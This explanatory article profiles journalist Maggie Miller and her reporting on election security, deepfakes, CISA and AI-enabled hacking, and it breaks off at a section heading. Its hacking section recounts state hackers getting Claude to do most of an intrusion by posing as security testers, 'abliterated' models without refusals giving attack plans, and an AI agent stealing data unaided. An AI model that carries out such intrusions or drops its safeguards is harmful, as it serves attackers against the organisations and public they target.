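# Maggie Miller's Politico reporting on AI-enabled cyber threats and CISA

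## Who Maggie Miller is and what she covers

Maggie Miller is an American journalist who reports on cybersecurity and national security for Politico, a Washington news organisation that specialises in politics and policy. She has covered the subject since 2017, for three successive publishers. In those years, Russian interference in the 2016 election and then a series of large intrusions into government and company networks turned computer security from a technical specialty into regular business for Congress and the White House. Miller often writes about the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the civilian US agency that helps defend federal networks and critical infrastructure, meaning systems the country depends on, such as power, water and, since January 2017, elections. When she discusses artificial intelligence, she mostly treats it as something that changes what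 hackers and propagandists can do.

Miller's latest confirmed position is from March 2026, when the streaming news channel LiveNOW from FOX interviewed her as Politico's cybersecurity reporter. The interview was about General Joshua Rudd's confirmation to lead both US Cyber Command, which runs the military's operations in computer networks, and the National Security Agency (NSA), which collects electronic intelligence. Miller said the post had been vacant since April 2025.

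### From the trade press to Politico

Miller comes from Austin, Texas. She has a degree in broadcast journalism from American University in Washington, with a minor in international studies, according to the guest biography in *Understanding Cyber Threats in Elections and Infrastructure with Maggie Miller* (2024), the transcript of a podcast that the security company Forcepoint recorded with her that October. *The Hill hires Miller to cover cybersecurity* (Roush, 2019) lists her internships at GRNlive, a network of foreign correspondents in London; at the British Embassy, where she helped monitor news about Britain; and at Voice of America, the US government's international broadcaster, where she helped cover the 2016 presidential election.

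She told Forcepoint's hosts that she had no background in technology and had applied for a wide range of policy work in Washington. She was hired by Inside Cybersecurity, an Inside Washington Publishers trade publication that follows regulation closely. She thought lawyers made up much of its readership. She started at the beginning of 2017, as the outgoing Obama administration was designating elections as critical infrastructure. "I fell into cybersecurity at the exact right moment," she said. According to Roush, her coverage there included election security, self-driving vehicles, rules for internet-connected devices and the cybersecurity debates in Congress.

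The Hill, a newspaper that covers Congress, hired Miller in May 2019. She reported there through the 2020 election and its aftermath, and through two of the incidents that did most to bring hacking to public attention. In the SolarWinds breach of 2020, which Miller remembers mainly for ruining her Christmas, intruders got into federal agencies by hiding malicious code in updates to widely used network software. In 2021, a ransomware attack led Colonial Pipeline to shut down a major fuel line to the East Coast. Miller remains proud of a story from these years about an Al Jazeera journalist in Qatar who sued the Saudi crown prince in the United States over a campaign of online harassment. The harassers had circulated doctored images of the journalist in compromising positions, which were cruder than the AI-made forgeries Miller later covered in elections.

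Miller then left The Hill for Politico, where she has said she started at the beginning of 2022. Talking Biz News, a site that tracks journalists' moves, gave December 29 as her last day at The Hill and mid-January as her start at Politico. Russia invaded Ukraine within weeks, and Miller recalled that for about two months she wrote only about the cyber side of the war and American support for Ukraine. She later interviewed Ukrainian telecom officials who were fending off heavy cyberattacks while half of their workforce was at the front.

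Some time after Miller arrived, Politico moved its cybersecurity reporters into its national security team. Zapler and Linzer, two of its senior editors, announced that Heidi Vogt, then the tech and cybersecurity editor, would become national security editor and bring Miller, Eric Geller and John Sakellariadis with her. They described the merger as a formality because Vogt's reporters already planned coverage and wrote joint stories with the national security desk. The choice of desk still matters, because editors can treat hacking as technology news, crime or a matter between states, and Politico chose to treat it as a matter between states.

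### The beat

According to her biography for the RSA Conference, a large annual gathering of the security industry, Miller covers the foreign adversaries Russia, China, Iran and North Korea, as well as cyber policy in Congress. Much of her foreign coverage concerns state-backed hackers, who work for a government or with its support. She told Forcepoint's hosts that their activity is harder to counter than ordinary cybercrime because it involves geopolitics.

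A story she named among her favourites, the negotiation of a United Nations treaty on cybercrime, involved both halves. Russia proposed the treaty in 2019. The United States and its allies suspected from the start that Moscow wanted legal cover for surveillance of its own citizens, but joined the talks because almost every government agreed cybercrime needed an international response. A UN committee approved a text in 2024, and digital rights groups objected that governments such as Russia's and China's could cite it to justify spying on their populations. The White House was still undecided that October, when Miller explained that an American vote in favour would endorse the text, while a vote against might shut Washington out of later revisions and leave them to Moscow and Beijing.

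On the domestic side, Miller covers CISA, which is part of the Department of Homeland Security and is neither a spy agency nor a police force. President Trump signed the law that created it from an older office in 2018. Much of its work is practical help, such as giving security tools to other federal agencies through the Continuous Diagnostics and Mitigation program. Starks (2026) described plans for that program in *What's next for CISA's CDM program*. Private companies own most of the country's critical infrastructure, and CISA mainly offers them warnings and advice. Its influence therefore depends heavily on staff, money and the trust of the people it advises, so changes in its budget or leadership are news on Miller's beat. In early November 2026, CISA still had only an acting director, Nick Andersen, who was nearing the legal time limit for that role. Starks (2026), in *Could Nick Andersen's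 leadership outlast the clock on his acting role?*, reported that Andersen had won praise and that there was no sign of a White House nominee.

Generative AI produces text, code, images, audio or video on request. A developer trains a model on a very large body of examples, and the model then generates new material that follows the patterns in them. This matters to a cybersecurity reporter because of deepfakes and AI-enabled hacking. A deepfake is an AI-made recording or image that shows a person saying or doing something they did not. In AI-enabled hacking, AI does part of the work of an attack. That part can be as small as a chatbot tidying up a criminal's fraudulent email, the sort of use Miller described in October 2024, or as large as AI agents running most of an intrusion themselves.

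CISA now also deals with high-end AI threats. In *AI hacking frameworks are speeding up cyberattacks*, Otto (2026) reported on December 1, 2026, that the agency and foreign counterparts had issued urgent guidance on "agentic offensive frameworks", software that lets AI agents carry out attacks. Swiss, Italian and German authorities issued similar alerts. The guidance and alerts all described familiar kinds of attack that now move faster and reach further, so readers should keep the date of Miller's 2024 remarks in mind.

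### Politico Pro and the morning newsletter

Many of Miller's stories go first, or only, to subscribers of Politico Pro, a paid service that Politico launched in 2011 for people who work on policy. Its customers include analysts, consultants and lobbyists, and it sells them news in 22 coverage areas and tools for tracking bills and regulations. It employs more than 300 journalists, whom it describes as nonpartisan, as a dedicated team within the Politico newsroom. Subscribers want to know early who is leaving a post, which committee has called a hearing and which agency has lost staff. That helps explain why so much of Miller's visible output covers personnel and oversight, and comparatively little covers how particular malware works.

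The subscription also limits what non-subscribers can see. Miller's Bluesky feed between May and November 2025 included seven Politico stories that she announced or that another user credited to her, and five of them were for Pro subscribers (Miller, 2025). Without the text of her Politico articles, an account based on interviews, her public posts and pages that name her can establish what she covered and how she explains it aloud, but not how she structured her stories or how much space she gave to people who disagreed.

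Miller hosted Politico's weekday cybersecurity newsletter, called Morning Cybersecurity or Morning Cyber, only temporarily. Roush's *Politico cybersecurity reporter Sabin is departing* reports that Sam Sabin wrote it for 15 months after joining Politico in early 2021. *Joseph Gedeon*, a profile from CEPA, a Washington policy institute, names Gedeon as a later author. In November 2024, after Gedeon left, Miller (2024), in *China is everywhere all at once*, greeted subscribers as their host and told them that she and "John", evidently Sakellariadis, would take turns for a few weeks while Politico looked for a permanent writer. The text of that edition survives as a copy on an anonymous blog, so its provenance is weak, but the greeting fits the rest of the succession. In March 2025, *Politico taps Nickel to cover cybersecurity* (Roush, 2025) reported that Dana Nickel, previously a digital producer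 at Politico, was now the newsletter's anchor. It is unclear whether Miller and Sakellariadis alternated for all of the roughly four months in between. An unsigned newsletter item is only weak evidence of Miller's work during that period and no evidence of it at other times.

### Framing and opinion

A reporter covering a threat chooses which attackers to write about, whom to interview and which consequences to describe. These choices make up the reporter's framing, and they can make a danger look large or small regardless of what the reporter believes. An opinion on AI risk would be Miller saying how dangerous she thinks the technology is or what the government should do about it. Her framing is easy to confuse with an opinion because her job is to cover alarming subjects.

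On the Forcepoint podcast, Miller described Chinese campaigns to get inside American infrastructure ahead of a possible war over Taiwan. She focused on a state attacker, relied on US government warnings, and emphasized the military risk that the railway or airline networks that carry troops might fail just as the troops had to move. Another reporter could write about what the same intrusions cost the railways, or about the companies that left the security holes open. Miller's framing reflects her desk and her sources, not her personal estimate of how likely such a war is.

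She also tends to say where a point comes from. For example, she said others had brought up to her that AI will remove the bad grammar that gives away many fraudulent emails. She told the hosts that she had "many thoughts on AI", but she mostly surveyed the technology's promise and dangers and Congress's trouble agreeing on a response. The opinions she volunteered as her own were civic ones. For instance, she said "as an American" that cybersecurity should stay bipartisan, and added that she did not believe this meant taking a political side.

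Her Bluesky feed needs to be read more cautiously because over half of its entries from those months in 2025 are reposts. Two of the reposts concern a dispute between Politico's management and its journalists' union, which accused the company of breaking the AI rules in their contract and took the matter to arbitration. These two are better evidence that Miller was sharing her union's side of a workplace dispute than that she distrusts AI, and they don't show what she thinks AI will do for hackers.

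Interviews also have weaknesses as sources. The hosts choose the questions, and Forcepoint's hosts recorded their interview 19 days before a presidential election, so its focus on voting reflects the timing at least as much as Miller's priorities. People also make mistakes when they speak off the cuff. Miller said she spent almost three years at Inside Cybersecurity, but the dates come to under two and a half. Asked how the European Union would vote on the cybercrime treaty, she guessed that it had its own vote at the United Nations and told listeners to double-check. The EU has no vote there; its member states vote separately. An editor would probably have caught both mistakes in a written article.

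## How she explains threats to elections

Miller spent much of the October 2024 podcast interview explaining how outsiders could interfere with an American election. She distinguished three threats: tampering with the machines that record and count votes; hack-and-leak operations, in which attackers steal private material from a campaign and pass it to others to influence public opinion; and disinformation, or false claims spread on purpose. She thought campaigns were easy to hack but that changing votes nationwide was nearly impossible. She said officials worried most about disinformation. Her main concern throughout was trust, because voters can lose faith in a result even if nobody has changed any votes.

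### Campaigns as easy targets

Her main example of a hack-and-leak operation was from 2024, when Iranian hackers got into the email of senior Trump campaign officials and sent some of what they found to the Biden campaign and to reporters, including one of Miller's colleagues at Politico. Politico began receiving emails from an anonymous AOL account on July 22 and broke the news of the hack on August 10, Fortune (2024) reported. The Trump campaign blamed hostile foreign sources but gave no specific evidence of Iran's involvement. The day before Politico's story, however, Microsoft had reported that an Iranian military intelligence unit used a former senior adviser's hijacked email account in June to send a spear-phishing message, a deceptive email aimed at one particular person, to a high-ranking official of a presidential campaign. US intelligence and security agencies formally blamed Iran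 for the Trump campaign hack on August 19, according to The Washington Times (2024).

Miller drew her explanation of why campaigns are vulnerable from former campaign officials, several of whom had compared campaigns to startups. A campaign forms quickly and changes constantly. It hires many young, badly paid people, who may work on their own laptops or on outdated equipment. Donors' money goes to advertising and wages, and security comes last. Staff who work very long hours without weekends will sooner or later click on a malicious email. Miller hesitated to call the methods that work against campaigns "attacks" and preferred "tactics". She thought ordinary criminals, as well as governments, could exploit these weaknesses.

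This explanation probably fits state and local races best. Miller said more than once that presidential campaigns may be better run, but the case she was explaining involved a presidential campaign. The target of the June email was also not necessarily as careless as her explanation implies, because the email came from the real account of someone the target had reason to trust.

She was less sure what such leaks do to voters. When she wrote about the Iranian leaks, readers sent her their thoughts about election integrity, and she took this as a sign that any interference worsens existing distrust. Readers who write to reporters are not a representative sample, but Jake Braun, a former White House official, similarly told Axios in *Election 2024's cyber chaos is kicking in* (2024) that even an unverified report of an attack on a campaign was enough to add to voters' doubts.

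In a Carnegie Endowment commentary, *The Misguided Emphasis on U.S. Political Campaign Hacks*, Wilde (2024) objected to treating campaign hacks and the security of the vote count as one "election security" problem. Vote counting is a fairly closed system in which officials can map the networks, check who is using them and compare the totals with paper ballots. Public debate has no such baseline, so nobody can reliably separate the effect of a foreign leak from that of ordinary politics. Wilde feared that officials who presented the two dangers as equally serious might themselves damage public confidence.

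Miller kept the two apart when she explained how they work, and she never suggested that a stolen email could change a vote total. She treated them together when she discussed trust. Wilde's objection applies there, because she had no measurement of how much the leak had reduced trust. Wilde also pointed out that a leak depends on Americans to use it, and he praised news organisations for handling the stolen Trump material cautiously. Miller's own newsroom was therefore one of the intended channels for the operation she was describing.

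### Why changing votes nationwide is so hard

Miller recalled that Russia's interference in 2016 included targeting voter registration databases in several states. These databases record who may vote and are separate from the machines that count ballots. Wilde said there were no indications that foreigners had tried to alter the count.

Votes would be hard to change nationwide because cities, counties and states run their own elections, with different machines and rules, and many voters use mail-in ballots. A method that works on one model of voting machine in one county may be useless in the next, so Miller considered it "pretty much impossible" for a country such as Russia to change everyone's votes.

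A few close states can decide a presidential election, however, and an attacker might need to succeed in only some of their counties. Variety alone offers less protection against that. Paper ballots and audits matter more because they let officials find and correct a wrong count. Local control also leaves some places poorly equipped. Miller said that many localities lacked the money to replace old computers or hire a security specialist, and that officials from both parties had welcomed federal grants for this. She said Congress had distributed almost $1 billion through the Election Assistance Commission over five or six years. It had not agreed on security requirements, because Republicans often objected to federal mandates on the states.

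Miller had seen voting machines' weaknesses demonstrated in August 2024 at DEF CON, an annual hacking conference in Las Vegas. Hackers take voting equipment apart at the conference's Voting Village and find flaws every year. One reason is that the machines are in storage most of the time and do not get the regular security updates that internet-connected devices receive, as a forensic examiner named Baggett explained in Nextgov's *Researchers race to document voting machine vulnerabilities ahead of November* (2024). Miller told her hosts not to conclude that a voter could do the same on election day, since poll workers would notice somebody dismantling a machine.

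Miller had written about this problem before, in a Politico article from the 2022 midterm season that the website Democracy Chronicles reposted. She opened by asking how hackers can look for flaws in voting machines without fuelling misinformation. She reported that the Voting Village had become much more political after the false fraud claims of 2020, and that its organisers were trying to control what information came out of it.

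Some election specialists think the event does more harm than good. In Votebeat's *Election officials like Tina Peters are a more pressing threat to elections* (2024), Jessica Huseman complained that some reporters cover it breathlessly, and quoted a Politico story from that August as an example, without naming its author. Jennifer Morrell of the Elections Group told Huseman that the village damages trust by exposing flaws in old systems that nobody uses any more, but Miller said some of the machines were still in use in parts of the country. Huseman did acknowledge that in 2017 Virginia withdrew approval from voting machines that kept no paper record, partly because of what hackers had done at DEF CON.

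Huseman's more serious point was about who is likely to tamper with equipment. Tina Peters, the clerk of Mesa County, Colorado, had the security cameras in a tabulation room turned off in 2021 and let an unauthorised man copy data from the voting system's hard drives. Some of it, including equipment passwords, ended up online. Colorado decertified the county's machines, and a jury convicted Peters in August 2024. Miller's reassurance that poll workers would notice a hacker applies to a voter tampering with a machine but not to an official who already has access to the equipment, and she did not discuss insiders in the interview.

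### How a small fault becomes a national story

Machines can also miscount without any attacker. Miller recalled a DEF CON speech about a county where the count was off by something like 200 votes because a scanner had misread folds in the paper ballots. She did not name the place, but the most likely match is the town of Windham, New Hampshire. A hand recount of its November 2020 race for four state legislature seats gave each Republican candidate just under 300 more votes than the machines had. Kristi St. Laurent, the Democrat who had asked for the recount, lost 99.

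In *New Hampshire SB 43 Forensic Audit Report*, Hursti, Lindeman and Stark (2021) traced most of the discrepancy to a folding machine that the town had leased for other purposes and used on absentee ballots. The ballots had score lines between the vote ovals, but the machine often put the crease through an oval instead. The scanners counted such a crease as a vote about 44 percent of the time, by the auditors' estimate. If a voter had already chosen four candidates, the most allowed, the crease could count as a fifth vote and cancel them all, which would explain why the Republicans lost votes in the machine count. The auditors found no malware, and the Republicans had won all four seats in both counts.

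If Windham was the case Miller had in mind, her figure was imprecise, but the episode supports her argument well. An office machine had produced the kind of discrepancy that people expect from fraud. During the investigation, social media users claimed that the auditors had rigged the random choice of a box of ballots to inspect, so the auditors let their audience choose another box.

In discussing disinformation, Miller argued that one faulty or hacked machine in one county affects few votes, but a post about it can reach millions of people, who may then doubt machines that work. She added that the post can have the same effect even if no one tampered with a machine. Failures of the devices that poll workers use to check in voters also cause suspicion. They change no votes, but queues grow, and people in them may assume that someone is trying to stop them from voting. Slow counting also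 leaves room for suspicion, because the results that news organisations announce on election night are preliminary and each state then takes time to certify its own. She advised paying attention to local election officials, who run the system and would know if something had gone wrong.

Events on election day, November 5, 2024, largely matched her account. Trump posted that there was talk of "massive CHEATING" in Philadelphia. Cait Conley, a senior adviser to CISA's director, told reporters that the agency had no data to support the claim, and a city commissioner on Philadelphia's election board said there was no truth in it. According to Roll Call's *US cyber-defense agency says voting secure nationwide* (2024), Conley was tracking no significant incidents that affected election infrastructure at a national level, but she described foreign influence operations as larger in scope and scale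 than in earlier elections.

Two details of that day fit Miller's account less well. An American candidate made the Philadelphia claim, whereas she had concentrated on foreign governments, as the authorities and social media companies did in public. Hoax bomb threats, which fall outside her three categories, disrupted the voting itself and led a Georgia court to keep several polling places open late. Many of the threats appeared to come from Russian email domains, although the FBI did not directly accuse Russia.

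### Deepfakes and CISA's guidance

Miller brought up AI while discussing disinformation. Her hosts asked about a false story, which a fake San Francisco television station had helped to spread, that Kamala Harris had been involved in a hit-and-run. Miller called the video false but did not say that AI had made it, and people can stage or mislabel a video without AI. She then turned to deepfakes and other AI-made media. From what she had heard, there had been "less of the doomsday scenario" than people expected. She also mentioned AI-generated images that Microsoft had linked to China. She thought they were meant more to exploit divisions in American society than to help either candidate.

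Most of the fakes Miller knew of that season had not reached a large audience, but a few had spread, especially on TikTok, before anyone debunked them. Corrections come too late for some viewers, who remember what they saw or distrust the people correcting it. Miller expected more pressure on social media companies to find, label and remove fakes, and she left open how the public could learn to recognise them. Later in the interview, she said AI could "supercharge" disinformation and make it much harder to combat.

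In guidance dated January 18, 2024, CISA (2024) told election officials that generative AI would probably not introduce new risks in that year's elections but might amplify existing ones. It reasoned that attackers already used phishing, impersonation and propaganda, and that AI would let them do so faster, more skilfully and at much lower cost. The agency said attackers could, for example, clone an election worker's voice to obtain sensitive information, flood an office's phone lines with calls from invented voters, produce false election records, or fake a video in which a voting-machine vendor appears to admit to a security problem.

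Digital technology, including AI, has made an old disinformation method practical for far more people by reducing the work it takes. In 1983, an Indian newspaper that the KGB had created published a fake letter suggesting that AIDS came from Maryland. Darren Linvill, a disinformation researcher at Clemson University, told PolitiFact that a handful of people can now complete that whole process in a couple of days.

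CISA recommended mostly familiar defences because the risks were familiar. It advised staff to confirm sensitive requests through a second channel and agree on a changing passphrase. These precautions work however convincing a cloned voice is, because staff no longer rely on the voice. Voters have no equally simple way to check whether a video is fake. CISA suggested that officials consider watermarks and similar techniques to help people verify which material came from them. It also advised officials to use .gov websites, explain their procedures early and build relationships with local media, which is close to Miller's advice to listen to local election officials.

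The two views are compatible, but they concern different questions. CISA was classifying risks for one election year, including break-ins at election offices as well as propaganda. Miller talked mainly about how false material affects voters. She did not say whether AI creates new kinds of risk, so CISA's conclusion on that point should not be attributed to her. When she said "less of the doomsday scenario," she was reporting what she had heard late in the campaign, whereas CISA had made a forecast nine months earlier.

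Conley repeated the forecast before the election, telling The Record, a cybersecurity news site, that AI would worsen some existing threats by making them easier to carry out. She gave a similar assessment on election night, saying that AI had increased the scale and sophistication of foreign influence operations but had not been a "game-changer" for election security, as Livesay (2024) reported in *CISA's Conley* for Inside Cybersecurity. She spoke as polls began to close, before she could know how people would respond to the results, and her agency's job included reassuring voters.

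Later research broadly supports both of them. According to *Generative Propaganda* (2025), a study of political uses of AI in Taiwan and India, the use of generative AI in 2024 to convince people of events that never happened was more limited than researchers had expected, with several important exceptions. *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns* (2026) cites research in which deepfakes were more likely to erode trust in elections and the media, as Miller worried they would, than to change how people felt about a candidate. It also reports that discussion of AI in elections has been criticized for concentrating on deception and neglecting routine uses, a criticism that also applies to Miller's interview. Campaigns and their supporters spent nearly $80 million broadcasting AI-made advertisements in the 2026 election cycle.

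The defences have also changed since 2024. Miller looked to social media companies to remove fakes, while CISA looked to well-supported local officials to answer them. By October 2025, technology experts had told Gross (2025) that platforms' weaker moderation and the Trump administration's cuts to federal cybersecurity work would make it easier for misinformation to spread before the midterms.

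## AI-enabled hacking and federal AI policy

Miller's traceable work on AI-enabled hacking consists of one Politico story and a few minutes of the Forcepoint interview. The story is from May 24, 2026, and a third-party site preserves it with Politico's headline and both bylines. *What to know about the AI models that are jolting Washington* (Miller and Mak, 2026) covers Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. It opens by noting that the two companies had spent a month "touting" the models' hacking capabilities. Researchers who had tried the models in controlled settings called those capabilities a "game-changer" and said the tools were advancing much faster than anticipated. Outside testers' findings are better evidence than a company's publicity, although a controlled test can't show how a model would do against defenders who fight back.

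Other Politico reporters have covered the subject, and their stories are easy to misattribute to Miller. *Hackers in Vegas take on AI* (Chatterjee, 2023) describes an exercise in which hackers probed AI models for weaknesses. Dana Nickel wrote a 2026 story about AI models without safeguards. Miller announced no story about AI-enabled hacking in her Bluesky posts from May to November 2025, but the surviving copy of her feed stops on November 13, the day Anthropic disclosed that year's most discussed case.

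In October 2024, Miller told the hosts of Forcepoint's podcast that AI could "supercharge" cyberattacks and make low-level ones easier. Her example was fraudulent emails with corrected grammar, which involve no new hacking technique. She said she did not want to sound like "huge doomsday", and that AI might also help intelligence agencies sort through billions of items of data or help with cancer research.

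She was more pessimistic about Congress. She said members were constantly introducing AI bills but could not agree on what exactly the problem was or how far government should go. She compared this to privacy, where both parties had wanted a federal law for years but had never passed one. She named Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, as the person leading on AI. Nineteen months later, Schumer was in the minority and still feared that Washington was not ready for AI hacking, according to Semafor's *The new era is here*.

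### How much of an attack AI does

An attacker usually studies the target, finds a weakness, writes or borrows code to exploit it, moves through the network and copies valuable data. A chatbot can help with any of these steps when a person asks, while an AI agent can carry out a series of them, using the result of each to choose the next.

*Adversarial Misuse of Generative AI*, published by Google in January 2025, reported that state-backed hackers had used Google's Gemini model to research targets, fix code, and write and translate text. Iranian groups used it most. Google concluded that the hackers were working more productively but had not gained new capabilities. Miller had described a similar pattern among low-level criminals three months earlier.

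The case Anthropic disclosed that November went much further. The company said that Chinese state-sponsored hackers had used its Claude model to target about 30 organisations in September 2025, and that the AI did 80 to 90 percent of the work. The operators broke the job into tasks that looked harmless in isolation and described the work to Claude as legitimate security testing. People chose the targets and approved the important steps. Only a few of the intrusions succeeded, and Claude sometimes reported finding passwords that did not work.

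News reports soon rounded this up to full automation. Axios' *The age of AI-powered cyberattacks is here* (2025) said Anthropic had called the campaign the first documented "fully automated" cyberattack, and Nickel (2026) later used the same description in *House lawmakers get a chilling demo of ‘jailbroken’ AI*. But in a letter to the national cyber director about the campaign, Senators Hassan and Ernst (2025) quoted Anthropic as calling it "largely executed without human intervention". The difference matters because the 80 to 90 percent is AI's share of the labour, and people still made the decisions on which the whole operation depended.

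A case that Google reported in May 2026 is harder to place on this scale. Google said it had thwarted criminals who used AI to find and target a previously unknown software flaw, which it described as the first known case of its kind. According to Semafor, the flaw could have let them bypass two-factor authentication, the second check that many services require after a password. AI may have done a smaller share of the work than in the Chinese campaign, but it found a kind of flaw that had been scarce and expensive, and that is valuable to attackers because no one has written a fix for it. The share of an attack that AI performs is therefore a poor guide to how dangerous its help was.

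That summer, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, detected an attack in which AI acted without human guidance. Tuquero (2026) reported in *AI agents are hacking systems without any input from humans* that the attacker stole data and carried out other unauthorised activity over several days. Leslie, an analyst at the security company Recorded Future, warned in Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026) that anyone waiting for "the first criminal copycat" was wasting time. Otto reported that by December, the software CISA and its foreign counterparts were warning about included a product named ARTEX.

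### The dispute over how much this changes

Sceptics mostly accept that attackers use AI but doubt that it calls for a new kind of defence. Experts in *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable* (Johnson, 2026) argued that the risks are real but that organisations can largely control them with established security practices. The reasoning is that an intruder who needs an unpatched server or a stolen password still needs it when using AI, so patching the server or requiring a second login check still stops the attack. Companies can handle their own AI agents in a similar way. Andrew Jones of Adaptive Security told Axios that companies should limit what their agents can reach and log what they do.

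Some of the doubt was about the evidence. Kevin Beaumont, a security researcher, complained that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise, the technical traces that let other organisations check whether the same intruders have been in their networks. He also expected existing detection tools to catch the openly available software the hackers had used. Outsiders could not check Anthropic's percentage, and Anthropic, which sells AI, has some interest in people believing that its model is powerful. However, it also had to admit that spies had used its product, which a company would be unlikely to invent.

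In November, Starks (2026) reported in *Cyberattack or no, parade of tech outages highlight need for resilient systems* that CISA's acting director, Nick Andersen, worried that the "vulnpocalypse", the flood of software flaws that AI has helped people find, might have overshadowed the need to withstand technical failures of every kind. He was speaking after a series of outages and a nationwide aviation ground stop that nobody had tied to a cyberattack.

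John Hultquist, the chief analyst at Google's Threat Intelligence Group, told Semafor that "the new era is here" and that people who still spoke of AI hacking as a future threat were wrong. His group's May case supports him. It also shows a gap in the sceptics' argument, since nobody can install a patch that does not exist. Other familiar measures still help when there is no patch, such as dividing a network so that one break-in does not open all of it.

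Speed is the harder problem for the sceptics. Axios expected hackers to use agents over the following months to make their existing operations cheaper and faster. A defence that works if applied within a month may fail if attackers need only a day. Large companies can apply defences sooner, but the poorly funded local governments that Miller described often can't. On the evidence up to December 2026, Hultquist was right that the change had already happened, and the sceptics were right about most of the remedies. It is still unclear how many organisations can apply those remedies in time.

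The best-known cases also give an incomplete picture of AI-enabled hacking. Anthropic could see the Chinese campaign because the hackers were using its service. Nickel described a closed briefing in April 2026 at which Homeland Security researchers showed House members "abliterated" models, whose refusal mechanism someone has switched off. Asked to plan an attack on a public celebration in Washington, an ordinary model refused and an abliterated one gave step-by-step instructions. The briefing was mainly about terrorism, but hackers can also use such models, and when they run one on their own computers, no AI company is in a position to notice.

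### What Washington asked for, and what became of it

Under President Biden, the federal response relied on three documents or campaigns, each for a different audience. CISA's secure by design campaign was for software makers. Jen Easterly, the agency's director until January 2025, wanted them to build in security instead of leaving it to customers. In a pledge that CISA launched in May 2024, companies promised to work towards seven goals within a year, including wider use of multi-factor authentication, fewer default passwords and the elimination of whole classes of flaws. The pledge was voluntary, and CISA had no power to punish a company that fell short.

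The campaign began as a response to ordinary bad software, but CISA applied the same thinking to AI. CISA's *Artificial Intelligence* page compares AI's security problems to those of earlier software whose makers left the burden of security to customers, and says fundamental security practices still apply. Cheap AI tools for finding flaws strengthen the case for the campaign, because attackers have less to find in products that ship with fewer flaws. AI can also help software makers. At an October 2025 event on security by design, Easterly said powerful AI could end "cybersecurity" as it exists today, according to *Easterly emphasizes power of artificial intelligence for software security* (Friedman, 2025). By then she was promoting the idea from outside government. Bob Lord and Lauren Zabierek, two of the officials who had led the campaign, left CISA in April 2025.

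The AI roadmap that CISA (2023) published that November was a plan for the agency itself and did not bind AI developers or infrastructure companies. According to Stanford HAI's *Lisa Einstein*, the roadmap's three main aims were to use AI to improve CISA's defensive work, to protect AI systems from attack, and to reduce the danger that people would use AI against critical infrastructure. Einstein led the work on it and became CISA's first chief AI officer in the summer of 2024, as Axios' *CISA names first-ever chief AI officer* (2024) reported.

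CISA now marks the roadmap "ARCHIVE", but that alone is weak evidence that the agency dropped it, since the plan covered only 2023 and 2024. Work on the first aim has continued. In CyberScoop's *CISA boasts AI automation improvements to threat analysis, mission support* (2026), agency officials said AI automation had been a boon in many areas, though they still faced some hurdles in adopting it.

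Biden's executive order on AI, signed on October 30, 2023, was the only one of the three that placed legal demands on AI companies. It told developers of the most powerful models to report to the Commerce Department on their training plans, on how they protected the models from theft and on the results of safety tests. Most of its other cyber provisions were instructions to federal agencies:

- Agencies responsible for critical infrastructure had to assess each year, with CISA, how AI might make their sectors more vulnerable.
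- The Department of Homeland Security had to write AI safety guidelines for infrastructure owners.
- The Pentagon and Homeland Security had to try out AI tools for finding and fixing flaws in government systems.

President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office. Homeland Security had already published its guidelines, but Commerce had proposed and never completed a rule for regular reporting by AI developers. The reporting requirement, the only part of the order that compelled companies to disclose anything, therefore depended most on the order remaining in force.

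Before the election, Miller had told Forcepoint's hosts that she couldn't imagine either administration neglecting AI, and that she expected the candidates to differ less starkly on it than on some other cyber issues. The revocation counts against the second prediction, but the first held up better. On June 2, 2026, nine days after her story with Mak, Trump signed an order of his own on AI and security. According to the House Republican Policy Committee's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the order directed agencies to develop cybersecurity standards and ways of evaluating advanced AI quickly, and to strengthen the government's own defences.

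The law firm McDermott's analysis, *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*, explains that the new order gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency and CISA 60 days to create a classified process for measuring models' cyber capabilities. They also had to set the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model" and design a framework for companies. Biden had required developers to report their own test results, but Trump told the government to build a test and made the framework voluntary.

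*New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, criticised the order as laissez-faire. It saw the White House's decisions to delay the order and soften an earlier draft as a sign of technology executives' influence. It also warned that rivalry over which agencies would lead the work could undermine it. The order gave CISA a formal role, but Miller's former Politico colleague Geller (2026) reported in *As the White House touts its AI task force* that by November the agency was missing from the task force. Experts told him that without CISA the group could have trouble working with the companies that run critical infrastructure.

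## Cuts to CISA and the strain on federal cyber defence

CISA's absence from the White House task force followed almost two years of cuts to the agency by the Trump administration. Miller reported on federal cyber defence during the first of those years, and the main public record of that work is a third-party copy of her Bluesky feed. The copy includes seven Politico stories. She announced six of them herself, and the seventh appears only in a post she reposted from another user. The posts give little more than a headline and a sentence or two about each story.

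### What Miller reported in 2025

On May 21, Miller (2025) announced a story about the Defense Information Systems Agency, which secures the Pentagon's networks. That day, the agency's top official had told senators it would lose 10 percent of its workforce to cuts and resignations, though it was trying to rehire for some roles.

In August, Miller and her colleague John Sakellariadis followed up on Politico's recent report that a hack of the federal courts' electronic case-filing system had affected several states. They reported that the courts were adding security measures and that the relevant congressional committees had received briefings in July. One person who attended a briefing said the hack was connected to a breach of the courts dating back to 2020. Later that month, Miller reported that Senator Ron Wyden wanted the Supreme Court to commission an independent review of both breaches.

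She also reported, citing two people familiar with the matter, that hackers had entered the networks of at least seven federal agencies through a flaw in Microsoft SharePoint, which organisations use to share documents. She added that Microsoft had blamed Chinese hackers. Her post did not name the agencies or describe what the hackers took.

The one story Miller did not announce herself had a headline about states sending out the "bat signal" for help with cyber threats amid federal cuts. The user who shared it in September credited her by name and wrote that state and local officials were banding together because the administration had turned its back on them. The post does not identify the states or explain how their arrangement worked.

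The other two stories were about personnel. Joe Francescon was to become deputy director of the NSA after a leadership shake-up there. Laurie Buckhout was leaving as the Pentagon's acting head of cyber policy, and nobody had been chosen to run the office in the short term.

Judging from seven stories, Miller seems to have kept returning to who has left, who is in charge, and who helps when an attack comes. That inference is shaky because she may have published many other stories without announcing them, and Politico Pro's customers pay for personnel news whether or not the government is in trouble. None of her posts blames a breach on the cuts.

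### How much CISA lost

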